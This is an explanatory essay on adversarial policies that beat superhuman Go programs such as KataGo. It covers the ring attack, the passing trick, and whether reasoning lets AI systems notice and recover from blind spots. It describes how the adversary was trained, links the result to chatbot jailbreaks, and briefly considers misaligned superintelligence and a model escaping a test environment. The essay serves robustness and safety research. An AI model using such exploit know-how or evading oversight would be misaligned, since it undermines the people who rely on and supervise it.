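# Can general reasoning let AI systems notice and recover from their own blind spots?

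## How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

An AI system's blind spot is a class of situations that it consistently and confidently gets wrong, although it does well elsewhere. People usually judge a system by its average-case performance, or how well it does on typical inputs. Someone who wants the system to fail cares about its worst-case performance, or how badly it does on inputs chosen to make it fail. The two can differ widely, and the board game Go is an unusually clear example. Go programs have outplayed the best humans since March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol four games to one. Less than seven years later, a far weaker program, and then a human amateur, beat AlphaGo's strongest public successor almost every time.

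People disagree about whether AI systems that can reason in a general way would lose to the same kind of trick. Much of the disagreement depends on details of the Go case, especially what the program computes before it moves and how long its estimate of the game stayed wrong.

### Go and KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) and *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) set out the rules. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, which all its stones share. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and an empty point that touches two stones of the same group counts only once. When the opponent occupies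 the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both, but the rules forbid playing in either one because the stone would have no liberties. A group with only one eye lacks this protection. Much of the skill in Go lies in judging which groups are safe and, when two groups have surrounded each other, which will run out of liberties first.

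KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is a free program that many professionals use for analysis, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still described it as state of the art among open-source programs. Its neural network has two outputs that matter for play. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning from the current position. If KataGo plays from the policy output alone, it acts as a policy network, meaning a neural network that maps a situation straight to a move without deliberation. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, rated the version they studied at the level of a weak professional when it does not look ahead.

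Normally KataGo adds tree search, which means looking ahead through possible moves and replies, guided by the network's own judgement of the positions reached. The search grows a tree of future positions, one position at a time. Each such step is a visit. It starts from the current position and walks down the tree, and at each of KataGo's own turns *x* it takes the move *c* with the highest value of

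$$\bar V(c) + \alpha \, \pi(c) \, \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate over all the positions that the search has reached through *c*, $\pi(c)$ is the probability that the policy output gives to *c*, $S(x)$ and $S(c)$ are the sizes of the subtrees rooted at *x* and *c*, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy output rates highly and the search has explored little. At the opponent's turns, the search applies the same formula with the values reversed and picks the reply that is worst for KataGo. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages above it. After a set number of visits, KataGo tends to play the move it has explored most.

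Visits per move thus measure how much the program looks ahead. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo overtakes the best humans at roughly 128 visits, and that at 512 visits it is rated more than 600 points above the world's top player. But the search has no independent check on the value output, which scores every position the search reaches except those where the game has ended.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its developers trained the policy output to match the moves the search selected, and the value output to predict the winner. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games and used, by their lower estimate, 15,881 days of computing on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

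### Training an opponent to exploit it

Self-play should remove weaknesses that are easy to find, since a program that has one will soon lose to a copy of itself that exploits it. Weaknesses that are harder to find might survive. To look for them, Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. But it had gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, though not the weights. KataGo's weights were also frozen, so it didn't learn from one game to the next. Freezing the weights helps the attacker, but it is a realistic condition, because anyone who can download a program can run a frozen copy of it.

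The adversary began with random weights and a much smaller network than its target's, 6 blocks of layers against 40. It played game after game against the frozen copy and learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo and imitating it would not help. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies, where a program in ordinary self-play would use its own. A beginner learns little from losing every game to a master, so the researchers started it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved it up to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it had reached the strongest version, they raised that version's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move. (A first run had ended in a trick that made KataGo pass too early, which the researchers blocked with a hand-written rule before they trained again.)

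The whole run took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against KataGo with the passing rule in place, at 4,096 visits. These shares are small, but KataGo's training used a lot of computation. The attack also needed about a million games with unlimited queries to the target, so nobody is likely to stumble on a weakness that way. Wang and colleagues point out that professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years without, as far as they knew, anyone exploiting it. But in a post quoted in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu wrote that developers had noticed some years earlier that programs of this type often misjudge the kind of position in question. On his account, no program had deliberately steered the game there before.

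### The attack, move by move

A Go expert on the team annotated one typical game, with KataGo playing black at 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened badly, and before move 10 KataGo's estimate of its winning chances was over 90%. A strong human would have judged the position similarly.

At move 20 the adversary began building a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group was dead, meaning it could not be saved. Elsewhere the adversary kept to the edges and left the centre to KataGo. The expert suspected this helped later, because a program that is already strong in an area tends not to answer moves there.

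KataGo surrounded the adversary's small group. At move 74 the adversary began using these "dead" stones and, over more than a hundred moves, drew a second, wider circle around the KataGo stones surrounding them. Meanwhile, KataGo's surrounding stones joined into a ring, a single group that loops around and connects back to itself, with the adversary's white stones both inside and outside it.

KataGo could have rescued the ring at any time up to move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin. The expert thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found one of the rescuing moves, but KataGo played elsewhere. After move 189 it could no longer save the ring, and it had no prospect of making up the loss in the 109 moves that followed.

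For most of a typical game of this kind, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. This estimate then collapsed, often a single move before the ring was captured. In some games it swung wildly before it settled, whereas the adversary's estimate changed slowly and was less extreme.

The expert also reviewed ten games that the adversary lost, and KataGo did not look much better in them. A ring, or a ring with one stone missing, had appeared in all ten. In four, the adversary missed a capture that was available immediately or on its next turn. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, but mostly with moves any player would make to tidy up a won game, so the escapes are weak evidence that its evaluation had detected the danger.

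The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, though it searched only 600 visits per move to KataGo's 4,096. Its win rate falls as KataGo searches more, but stays well above zero even at enormous amounts of search. Of ten sample games that the team posted on its page *Cyclic attack*, the adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by more than 150. The margins are large because the adversary either captures the ring or has given away most of the board for nothing.

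### Who can beat whom

The program that beats KataGo 97% of the time is itself a very weak player. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, played it twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team then put it on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. The researchers acknowledge that the test was flawed because the adversary still planned as though its human opponents were KataGo. They doubt that a better model of people would have helped it much, because its skill carried over poorly even to other versions of KataGo. So KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and beginners beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues were looking for this circular pattern, because a program that won by being stronger overall would not have revealed a specific weakness.

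People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. The team's page *Human games* records that he beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, when each was searching with 100,000 visits per move. On the Go server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available there. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as usual, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat that program after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone.

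Pelrine is no beginner. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer that appeared soon after the result, puts him at amateur sixth dan when he was active and likens that to an international master in chess. He is weak only by the standard of the programs he beat. The explainer reduces the method to a recipe:

- make a small group inside the opponent's territory, and let the program surround it;
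- loosely surround the stones that are doing the surrounding;
- start filling their liberties, even if a count suggests that the race is lost, because the program will often play somewhere else.

A commenter there objected that the humans were only carrying out a strategy that took a computer considerable processing to find. That is true, and it affects how likely anyone is to discover such a weakness, but it matters much less after the discovery because a strong amateur can then learn the method from game records.

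Other Go programs share this weakness. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both at superhuman settings. It had no further training and still predicted its opponent's replies as if it were playing KataGo. Those win rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat either program. Players have since used the attack by hand against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

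### Why rings?

Wu hypothesises that KataGo miscounts the liberties of ring-shaped groups. Its network passes information between neighbouring points, layer by layer, so a simple way to count liberties is to pass a running total from each stone to the next. This works when a group branches like a tree. In a ring, the totals keep circulating and the same liberties are counted two or three times, so a group close to capture looks very safe. He guesses that large rings whose safety is in doubt appear in fewer than one in a thousand natural games, too few to push the network towards a correct method. In the comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he put his confidence in the general picture above 70%, but said he had no explicit confirmation of the double counting.

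There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. Wu reported that the misjudgement went away when he edited positions so that the surrounding group no longer formed a ring, while keeping the other tactical features. Wang and colleagues built pairs of positions that differ by a stone or two, which breaks the ring but changes almost nothing else. The best moves and the safety of every group stayed the same, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

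The evidence is weaker for Wu's account of where the error comes from. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. According to the project's page *Vision transformer*, the program played at about the level of the strongest professionals, but a retrained adversary still beat it with rings in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the neighbour-to-neighbour design is not the cause. They now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may have little reason to explore such positions. Wu had said beforehand that a transformer might or might not share the weakness. A faulty count could arise in either kind of network, so he may still be right about the arithmetic even if he is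 wrong about its origin.

### From Go programs to reasoning models

The ring positions are adversarial inputs, meaning inputs chosen by someone to make a system fail. The adversary produced them through legal play. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and revises the attack until it works. Wang and colleagues' second run was adaptive because they trained the adversary against a version of KataGo that already had their rule against early passing. Researchers have also retrained the adversary against versions of KataGo that had practised on rings.

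A reasoning model is a language model, a network that produces text, trained to write out a long line of reasoning before it answers. Its thinking time, also called inference-time compute, is the amount of computation it uses for this reasoning. A policy network does the same fixed amount of computation on every position and returns a move, so it cannot work longer on a hard position or revise its first choice. A reasoning model builds its answer piece by piece, using what it has already written, so it can propose an answer, test it and drop it. Faced with a ring, it could in principle list the liberties one at a time and skip those already on the list. If Wu is right, KataGo's network lacks this kind of bookkeeping.

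Tree search falls somewhere between the two. It can use more computation, but only to look at more positions, and the network's value output scores nearly all of them. A reasoning model has no such fixed procedure. It could count, look for a similar case, or try to work out why its opponent is making such odd moves.

It may not do any of this well. *TsuGO* (2026) tested language models on life-and-death problems, Go exercises that ask for the move that saves or kills a group. Most of the wrong answers came from badly organised search, in which the model never considered the right line or accepted a weak one as decisive. Many others came from losing track of the board partway through a sequence of moves, including which stones had been captured and how many liberties were left.

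## The argument that a reasoning system would catch the trick

A person who loses a game in a baffling way can ask what went wrong. If an AI system could do that too, the trick that beat KataGo might work on it once or not at all, and KataGo's losses would reveal little about how that system fails. This hope doesn't depend on the system's skill at Go, so it doesn't matter here that current language models may lose track of the board.

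### Not falling for it twice

This argument developed in online discussions in 2023, after the press reported Pelrine's wins. One participant doubted that anyone could beat a Go professional in the same way. Some extremely strange sequence of moves might disable a professional, but the participant found it hard to believe that another person could easily learn to play it. Even if a simple trick existed, the professional probably wouldn't fall for it twice. A Go program would keep falling for it, because the only known remedy was to have the program play many games against the trick. An attacker could then find a new one.

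Another participant attributed the difference to metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. KataGo had learned something that usually works but falls short of understanding. A person in that position would lose once or twice, realise they had misunderstood something, and try to work out what it was. KataGo can't do this, so the trick keeps working. The participant suspected that language models often have the same fault, but was very cautious about applying the Go result to other systems.

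A player of about amateur third dan gave an example of what this reasoning would look like on the board. Suppose two groups have surrounded each other, one with 21 liberties and the other with 20. Each turn fills one liberty, so following the race to its end means looking about 40 moves ahead. A competent player instead counts the liberties on each side and applies the rule that the group with more liberties wins. Someone who knows why the rule is true can apply it to a ring as well as to any other shape. Counting is also an independent check on the player's intuition. If a group feels safe but the count comes out one short, the player has a reason to distrust the feeling.

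The participant who doubted that a professional would fall for the exploit twice mainly argued that it was evidence, though inconclusive, that deep learning (the training of large neural networks) lacks something important that human intelligence has. But if KataGo was exploitable for that reason, a future system that has the missing ability should be much harder to exploit, and a weakness in a game engine would be weak evidence about that system.

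### The driver and the dummies

A thought experiment from a separate discussion, about the team's first attack on KataGo, illustrates how deliberation can make up for bad intuition. The attack made KataGo pass too early. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) explains that the adversary secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, played a few hopeless stones there and passed. KataGo was far ahead by any human judgement and passed too, which ended the game. The computer scoring rules credited an empty region to a player only if it touched none of the opponent's stones, and they removed a stone as dead only if it could not have survived even without resistance. The hopeless stones therefore stayed on the board, the empty space around them counted for nobody, and the adversary won with its corner.

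A critic of this result asked readers to imagine a driver on a road strewn with fairly realistic dummies of children. The driver realises that they are dummies and takes less care around them, but one in a thousand is a real child. A tired driver who relies on instinct will sooner or later hit a child, whereas an alert driver will notice signs of life in a few of the figures, start checking, and slow down enough to avoid the real children.

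The tired driver stands for KataGo with very little search. Its network gives a pass by the opponent such a low probability that the search never covers it. With a reasonable amount of search, KataGo's search includes the case where both players pass, which loses the game, so KataGo plays on.

The critic concluded that KataGo had no flaw worth fixing, since some gaps in intuition are acceptable if deliberation covers them. Driving schools could put dummies and the occasional real child on their practice roads, but learners would then give less attention to more common dangers or drive slowly everywhere.

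The analogy suits the passing trick better than the ring attack. Once both players pass, the game is over and the rules determine the score, so even a short search reaches a result that doesn't depend on the network's judgement. A ring may be many moves from capture, and until the search gets that far, it relies on the network's value output, which is the part that errs. The driver is in a better position, because anyone who looks closely can tell a living child from a dummy.

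### The five premises

The argument from reasoning rests on five premises about the system:

1. Deliberation can reach the right answer where intuition gives a wrong one.
2. The system notices when it needs to deliberate.
3. Once it has noticed, it recovers.
4. This still works against an opponent who knows how the system reasons and adapts to it.
5. The system learns from a defeat, so the same trick does not work again.

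Noticing means recognising that a situation is unfamiliar, or that one's own judgement of it may be wrong. Recovery means going from a wrong answer to the right one and acting on it. If all five premises hold, the game engine lost to the exploit because it lacked abilities that reasoning systems have, so its loss predicts little about hidden failures in those systems.

The argument goes wrong in different ways depending on which premise is false. Suppose first that deliberation cannot reach the right answer because it relies on the same mistaken judgement as intuition. The system may then notice that something is odd, think for a long time and confirm its error. Similarly, counting three times doesn't help a Go player whose method of counting liberties is faulty. KataGo would be a good model of such a system.

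If a system fails only at noticing a problem, it could solve the problem but never tries. Making it deliberate about everything would take a lot of computation and would not fix this, because any situation involves far more assumptions than a system can check. The system would still have to pick out the doubtful one, and a good trick gives it no reason to question that assumption.

A system that notices a blind spot but does not recover is harder to assess, because much depends on when it notices and what else it can do. In the game that the Go expert annotated, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time up to move 189, so an alarm at move 190 would have been correct but too late to help. Outside a game, though, a system that realises it can't handle a situation can often stop and ask someone. Failure to recover would then cause a delay, which is usually better than a wrong action.

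Suppose instead that everything works except against an adaptive opponent. The system would cope with odd situations that arise by chance and with tricks devised for a different system. That would be valuable, since few natural situations are traps. But it would help little here, because the researchers found the ring attack by training against KataGo itself. An attacker who knows what makes the system suspicious can try to keep everything looking normal until it is too late.

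Without learning, the system would defeat most attacks, but anyone who found one that worked could reuse it until somebody retrained the system. A human professional remembers a loss, and other professionals hear about it. (The comparison with KataGo would be fairer if someone wiped the professional's memory after each game, since the adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo.) Learning cannot replace the other abilities, however, because a system that only learned from its defeats would still lose once to every new trick. In Go that means losing one game, but in other settings a single success could let an attacker steal something or cause an accident before the system had learned from it.

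### Why the premises must hold together

A defender might accept that no premise is perfectly true and reply that each is true most of the time. But noticing and recovery are successive steps, so their rates multiply. Let $n$ be the share of attacks that the system notices, and $r$ the share of those noticed attacks from which it recovers. The share it stops is $n \times r$. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it notices 90% of attacks and recovers from 80% of those it notices:

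$$0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$$

A system that notices 90% of attacks and recovers from 80% of those it notices stops 72 out of 100 attacks and loses to 28. Improving only one of these rates helps up to a point, since even with perfect recovery the system would lose to the 10 attacks it didn't notice. To stop 99 out of 100 with equal rates, it would need to notice about 99.5% of attacks and recover from about 99.5% of those.

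The limits of deliberation also limit $r$, the share of noticed cases that the system gets right. If it could not work out the right answer in a quarter of the cases it notices, however long it thought, then $r$ cannot exceed 75%.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 28% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be $1 - 0.72^5$, or about 81%, after five attempts and about 96% after ten. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker can drop the variants that the system noticed and refine those it missed. In the worst case, every remaining attack comes from the 10% that the system doesn't notice, and the 90% figure no longer applies. But a system that learns may get better at spotting attacks with each one it sees.

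The argument depends on high detection rates against attacks chosen because they succeed. A high rate on a varied sample is much weaker evidence, because the average includes many attacks that a determined opponent would discard.

### The view that capability does not bring robustness

Gleave and colleagues draw a different lesson from the Go result and reject the assumption that weaknesses like this one disappear as systems improve, so that superhuman AIs "will always be wise to such attacks". About a decade earlier, researchers found that they could fool image classifiers, programs that label pictures, by adding static too faint for a person to see. Many made the same assumption then, expecting that a classifier as capable as a human would not make such a silly mistake. KataGo's losses to an amateur count against that expectation. Wang and colleagues also conclude that robustness needs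 a dedicated effort and will not simply follow from greater capability.

One member of the team recalled that, at the start of the project, about half the people who commented on it thought the team was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness, while the other half thought the weakness was too obvious to need demonstrating. Both groups were usually very confident. The researcher had thought weaknesses existed but was unsure how hard they would be to find, and came to believe that scale improves robustness less than expected.

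KataGo's defeat refutes the claim that strength on typical inputs guarantees strength on inputs chosen by an adversary. But the argument from reasoning relies on the narrower ability to question one's own judgement and work out a correction. KataGo lacks that ability, so its defeat cannot show that a system with it would fail.

Adam Gleave, who led the research, seems to accept part of this. On Reddit, he was sympathetic to the idea that search-like methods, or neurosymbolic ones that combine neural networks with explicit rules, might solve the problem. He was concerned that enlarging neural networks was getting much more attention and money, and that people would be tempted to expect human-level robustness automatically once a network reached human-level average performance. Developers have since put great effort into reasoning models, which partly answers this concern. But KataGo's programmers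 wrote its search procedure, and only the network's judgement was learned. A reasoning model also learns how to check its answers, so an attacker may be able to exploit a weakness in the checking itself.

By July 2024 the team had tested three defences for Go programs. The defences helped, according to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, but new adversaries had beaten all of them. Gleave told Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024) that if researchers could not solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, they had little prospect of soon fixing similar problems such as jailbreaks, prompts that make a chatbot give out harmful information it has learned to withhold. Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, thought the main lesson was how poorly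 we understand the systems we build, though the result might superficially suggest that people will keep important advantages over AI for some time.

Gleave's inference from Go to chatbots is open to dispute. It assumes that the difficulty depends on the task, so a harder task should make things worse. Someone who trusts reasoning would say that it depends on the kind of system, and would expect a less specialised one to do better even on a harder task. A good reply is that Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, so a system at least has a standard to check its judgements against. A chatbot has no comparable standard for judging whether a polite request is part of a trick, so a system that reasons well may have a harder time checking itself in conversation than in Go.

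Others think size alone might help more than the Go result suggests. One commenter noted that programs like KataGo have roughly 100 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The commenter guessed that this might be a thousand times too few, extrapolating from a theory about how large a network must be to resist adversarial inputs. The estimate is rough and assumes Go is about as hard as recognising images. If it were right, larger systems might have fewer blind spots whether or not they could reason about them.

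### Metacognition in language models

*Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, a more recent essay that draws on research up to late 2025, also argues that metacognition is important. (An LLM is a large language model, and slop is output that looks convincing but contains errors.) The essay distinguishes skill at a task, such as adding three and negative five, from skill at managing one's thinking, such as thinking "better double-check that" before answering. Much of the second skill lies in having that thought at the right moment.

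People acquire these habits through practice and then largely stop noticing them. They seldom write them down, which may be one reason a model trained on text picks them up less readily than grammar or facts. The essay cites one study that compared people and reasoning models directly. Kargupta and colleagues (2025) recorded people thinking aloud and analysed the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. People spent much more effort thinking about how to proceed. The models could do this too, but often did not unless prompted.

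That evidence partly supports both sides. It suggests that 2025 models were bad at noticing when to deliberate. But if they already have the relevant behaviour and merely fail to use it, developers may be able to train them to use it more often, and they have a commercial reason to try because better-managed thinking wastes less computation. The essay predicts that the gap will narrow or close in the near future. However, most of its evidence concerns ordinary mistakes on problems that weren't designed to deceive. A model could get much better at catching its own mistakes and still be easy to mislead for someone who knows which mistakes it checks for.

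### Could people exploit a superintelligence this way?

Some people found the Go result encouraging. A superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost everything, might be misaligned, pursuing goals its makers did not intend. If it also had blind spots, people might use one to stop it, much as Pelrine used one to beat KataGo. One commenter suggested that such blind spots could serve as a last line of defence.

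A superintelligence would presumably be better than people at noticing a trap and getting out of it, which counts against the hope of defeating a hostile one through a blind spot. Even if it were not better, people would have to find the blind spot first. The researchers had a frozen copy of KataGo to practise on, and they still nearly gave up on the ring attack before the training began to work. Nobody is likely to have such a copy of a hostile superintelligence in time to study it. If the system kept training larger versions of itself, an attack on an old version might not work on the new one.

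One participant thought people could have found the ring attack by brainstorming, without a copy of the system to train against. A group might list a thousand ideas, including "it gets confused when a group is circular", and a hundred good players could test them all within ten weeks. Another participant doubted this, because keen players had already had years to find the attack without success. Similarly, human reviewers of software tend to overlook the same bugs, while fuzzers, tools that feed a program large amounts of automatically generated input, routinely find serious faults in code that experts have examined for decades.

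The same considerations make blind spots more dangerous in systems that people rely on. A company that sells access to a well-behaved model lets outsiders query it and often keeps the same version in service for a while, so attackers can practise on it, which they couldn't do with a hostile system in hiding. A single success may be enough, for instance if it lets a model out of an isolated test environment. Better reasoning would help protect the well-behaved model, but it would also make a misaligned one harder to stop with a trick. Anyone who counts on blind spots as a last defence therefore has to hope that reasoning lets the well-behaved model catch tricks but doesn't do the same for the misaligned one.

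## What extra search did and did not fix in Go

The premise of the argument from reasoning is that deliberation can correct wrong intuitions. Go programs are convenient for testing this because the same network can play with no search, a little search, or far more than anyone would use in a real game. Wang and colleagues describe KataGo's tree search as a form of simulation and self-reflection, and they measured how well both of their attacks worked as the program searched more. A few dozen visits per move stopped the passing trick, but the ring attack still won most of its games when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

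### The passing trick

The passing trick gets KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game while the scoring rules favour the adversary. Against KataGo without search, the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games, after training that took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's own. The researchers also examined the network's predictions in 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. After KataGo's last move, its network always put its winning chances above 99.5%, and on average predicted a win by about 135 points, when KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86.

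When KataGo searched just 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, partly because the adversary planned its moves as if KataGo would not search. When the researchers made the adversary simulate KataGo's search exactly, it won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. From 32 visits on, it could not exploit KataGo at all. Letting the adversary look further ahead did not help.

Search works so well here because the losing line is only two moves long and ends the game, so the scoring code counts it as a loss whatever the network predicts. Once the search finds the opponent's pass in reply, it keeps returning to that reply, and the average value of passing drops.

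The adversary had trained only against versions of KataGo that didn't search, so a longer attack on versions that did might have found a more robust form of the trick. But it is hard to see what that form would be, since KataGo only has to look two moves ahead to find the loss.

### Rings at ten million visits

The ring attack also won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% at one million visits, and 72% at ten million. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and are about a hundred times what ELF OpenGo used in tournament games against human professionals. Going from 4,096 to ten million visits multiplied KataGo's search by about 2,400 and raised its win rate from 3% to 28%.

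The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the gap between 82% and 72% could be chance. The researchers also had to run the largest searches on many processor threads to finish them in reasonable time, which makes KataGo somewhat weaker at a given number of visits. But the adversary could have done better too. It lost 9 of its 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and in 5 of those it made a mistake in a position that was certain to win. In all five, it found the right move when it modelled KataGo's search more accurately. Had it won those games, its record would have been 46 out of 50, or 92%. Some of the apparent benefit of search may therefore come from the adversary mispredicting KataGo rather than from KataGo understanding rings better.

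Tseng and colleagues ran similar tests on later networks, most of which had trained on ring positions. Each adversary had trained against the network it faced.

| Network under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 100% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
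| KataGo, December 2023, with practice on rings | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, with practice on rings | 65,536 | 27% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more practice on rings | 4,096 | 75% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more practice on rings | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Network hardened over nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | Tseng and colleagues |
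| Network hardened over nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer, no practice on rings | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

Extra search helped wherever there are two figures to compare. But it did not fix the problem. The team estimates that the December 2023 network needs 64 visits to play at a superhuman level, and with a thousand times as many visits it still lost more than a quarter of its games to an opponent that plays badly.

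Tseng and colleagues propose a measure of how well a program corrects its mistakes by searching longer. This measure, inference-compute robustness, is the rate at which the program's win rate against an adversary rises with more computation per move. For comparison, they increase a network's search while it plays a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the program is searching more without finding its mistake. By this standard, none of their defended networks was strongly robust against the strongest adversaries.

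More search helped the same networks against some other attacks. One adversary, which leaves many of its stones one move from capture, won 81% of games against the hardened network at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. It wins when the network fills in the last liberty of its own large group, a mistake that is punished on the next move. Another attack gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, after which a rule against repeating an earlier board position stops it from recapturing. That adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits and also won less often with more search. Search probably helps in both cases because the damage appears within a few moves, so simulating the rules reveals it.

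### Depth decides what search can find

If the adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more, KataGo may be judging rings better, or it may be building fewer of them. Wang and colleagues compare the second possibility to a person who dislikes mushrooms and so rarely eats a poisonous one, whether or not they can tell which are poisonous. To separate the two, their Go expert reviewed games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the adversary. In ten of them, he identified the last position where KataGo could still have won. The team then had KataGo choose a move again from each position with increasing amounts of search.

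At 1,600 visits KataGo chose wrongly in all ten positions, as it had in the games. It found a winning move in two at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000. In one position, though, it found the right move at 50,000 visits, switched to an inconclusive one at 100,000 and returned to the right one at 250,000. Overall, the extra search corrected the mistake in most of these positions, using search budgets that are practical for serious analysis.

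The adversary that produced these positions had trained only against KataGo at up to 256 visits. The final adversary trained against KataGo at up to 131,072 visits and set deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture of the ring came an average of 8.4 moves after the last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 in 25 wins against KataGo at lower search. The difference is modest but unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.014). The expert also found the later positions more complex.

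Then the team gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, again taken from the last point where it could have won. It chose a losing move in all five. Five positions are a small sample, but a billion visits is around a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other. The researchers conclude that search helps make a program more robust but will not remove this weakness without a revolution in hardware.

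As the adversary trained, its traps also came to play out over more moves. Partway through, it was beating KataGo when KataGo used no search, by attacking large groups that it could capture almost at once. These attacks won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The attacks that later succeeded at that level seemed to need at least three moves between the fatal mistake and the capture.

In one position with a three-move gap, KataGo still chose wrongly at a million visits and got it right only at 2.5 million. If 200 points are open, there are almost eight million sequences of three moves, so a blind search would need a few million visits to have a fair chance of finding a particular one. KataGo's search is normally far more efficient because its network guides it toward promising moves, but that guidance seems to have helped very little in this position.

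### Why the search inherits the mistake

If the network misjudges a ring, both outputs that steer the search may be wrong. The policy output may give low probabilities to the moves that lead to the capture, so the search tries them late. The value output shows KataGo winning in every position where the ring is still on the board, however close it is to capture.

The error ends when the search reads all the way to the capture. The simulation then removes the captured stones, the ring is gone, and the network can judge the remaining position correctly. So the rules of the game provide information that doesn't share the network's blind spot, but the search has to reach the capture to use it.

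Even then, the right answer may take a while to come through, because the search averages the values of all the positions it has reached after a move. Suppose it has examined 1,000 such positions. In 990 of them the ring is still there and the network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning. In the other 10 the adversary has captured the ring and the network gives KataGo 1%. The average is

$$0.99 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.9802$$

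so the move still looks like a near-certain win. The average comes down only as the search sends more of its visits into the branch with the capture, which it will do, because at the opponent's turns it favours the reply that is worst for KataGo. With unlimited visits the search would read every line to its end and never make a mistake. But a frozen program has to choose a move after a finite number of visits, and the adversary trained to keep the capture beyond their reach.

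### Counting a race

A different kind of deliberation gets around this, as the amateur third dan's race of 21 liberties against 20 shows. In the simplest kind of race, the groups share no liberties, neither has an eye, and each move fills exactly one liberty. The player with 21 liberties then needs 20 moves to capture the other group, and the opponent needs 21. If the opponent starts, the player with 21 liberties captures on move 40, one move before the opponent would. If the player with 21 liberties starts, the capture comes on move 39. More generally, the player to move wins such a race if their group has at least as many liberties as the opponent's.

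A person only has to count, whereas a search has to read about 40 moves ahead. With just two options at each turn, that makes

$$2^{40} = 1{,}099{,}511{,}627{,}776$$

possible lines, or about 1.1 trillion. A billion visits would cover fewer than one in a thousand of them.

This figure overstates the difficulty because a real search doesn't need to read every line. Most of the lines fill the same liberties in a different order and reach the same position. A program that treated them as equivalent would have far less to read, though knowing that the order is irrelevant is already most of the counting rule. A network that evaluated moves well could also guide the search straight down the main line, which is only 40 moves long. But length alone can make a program misread a position. In a ladder, one of the first tactics beginners learn, each side has only one sensible move at every turn, and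 the sequence can run for dozens of moves across the board. Wang and colleagues report that Go programs misread ladders even with thousands of visits per move. KataGo does better because Wu wrote a separate routine that reads ladders and passes the result to the network.

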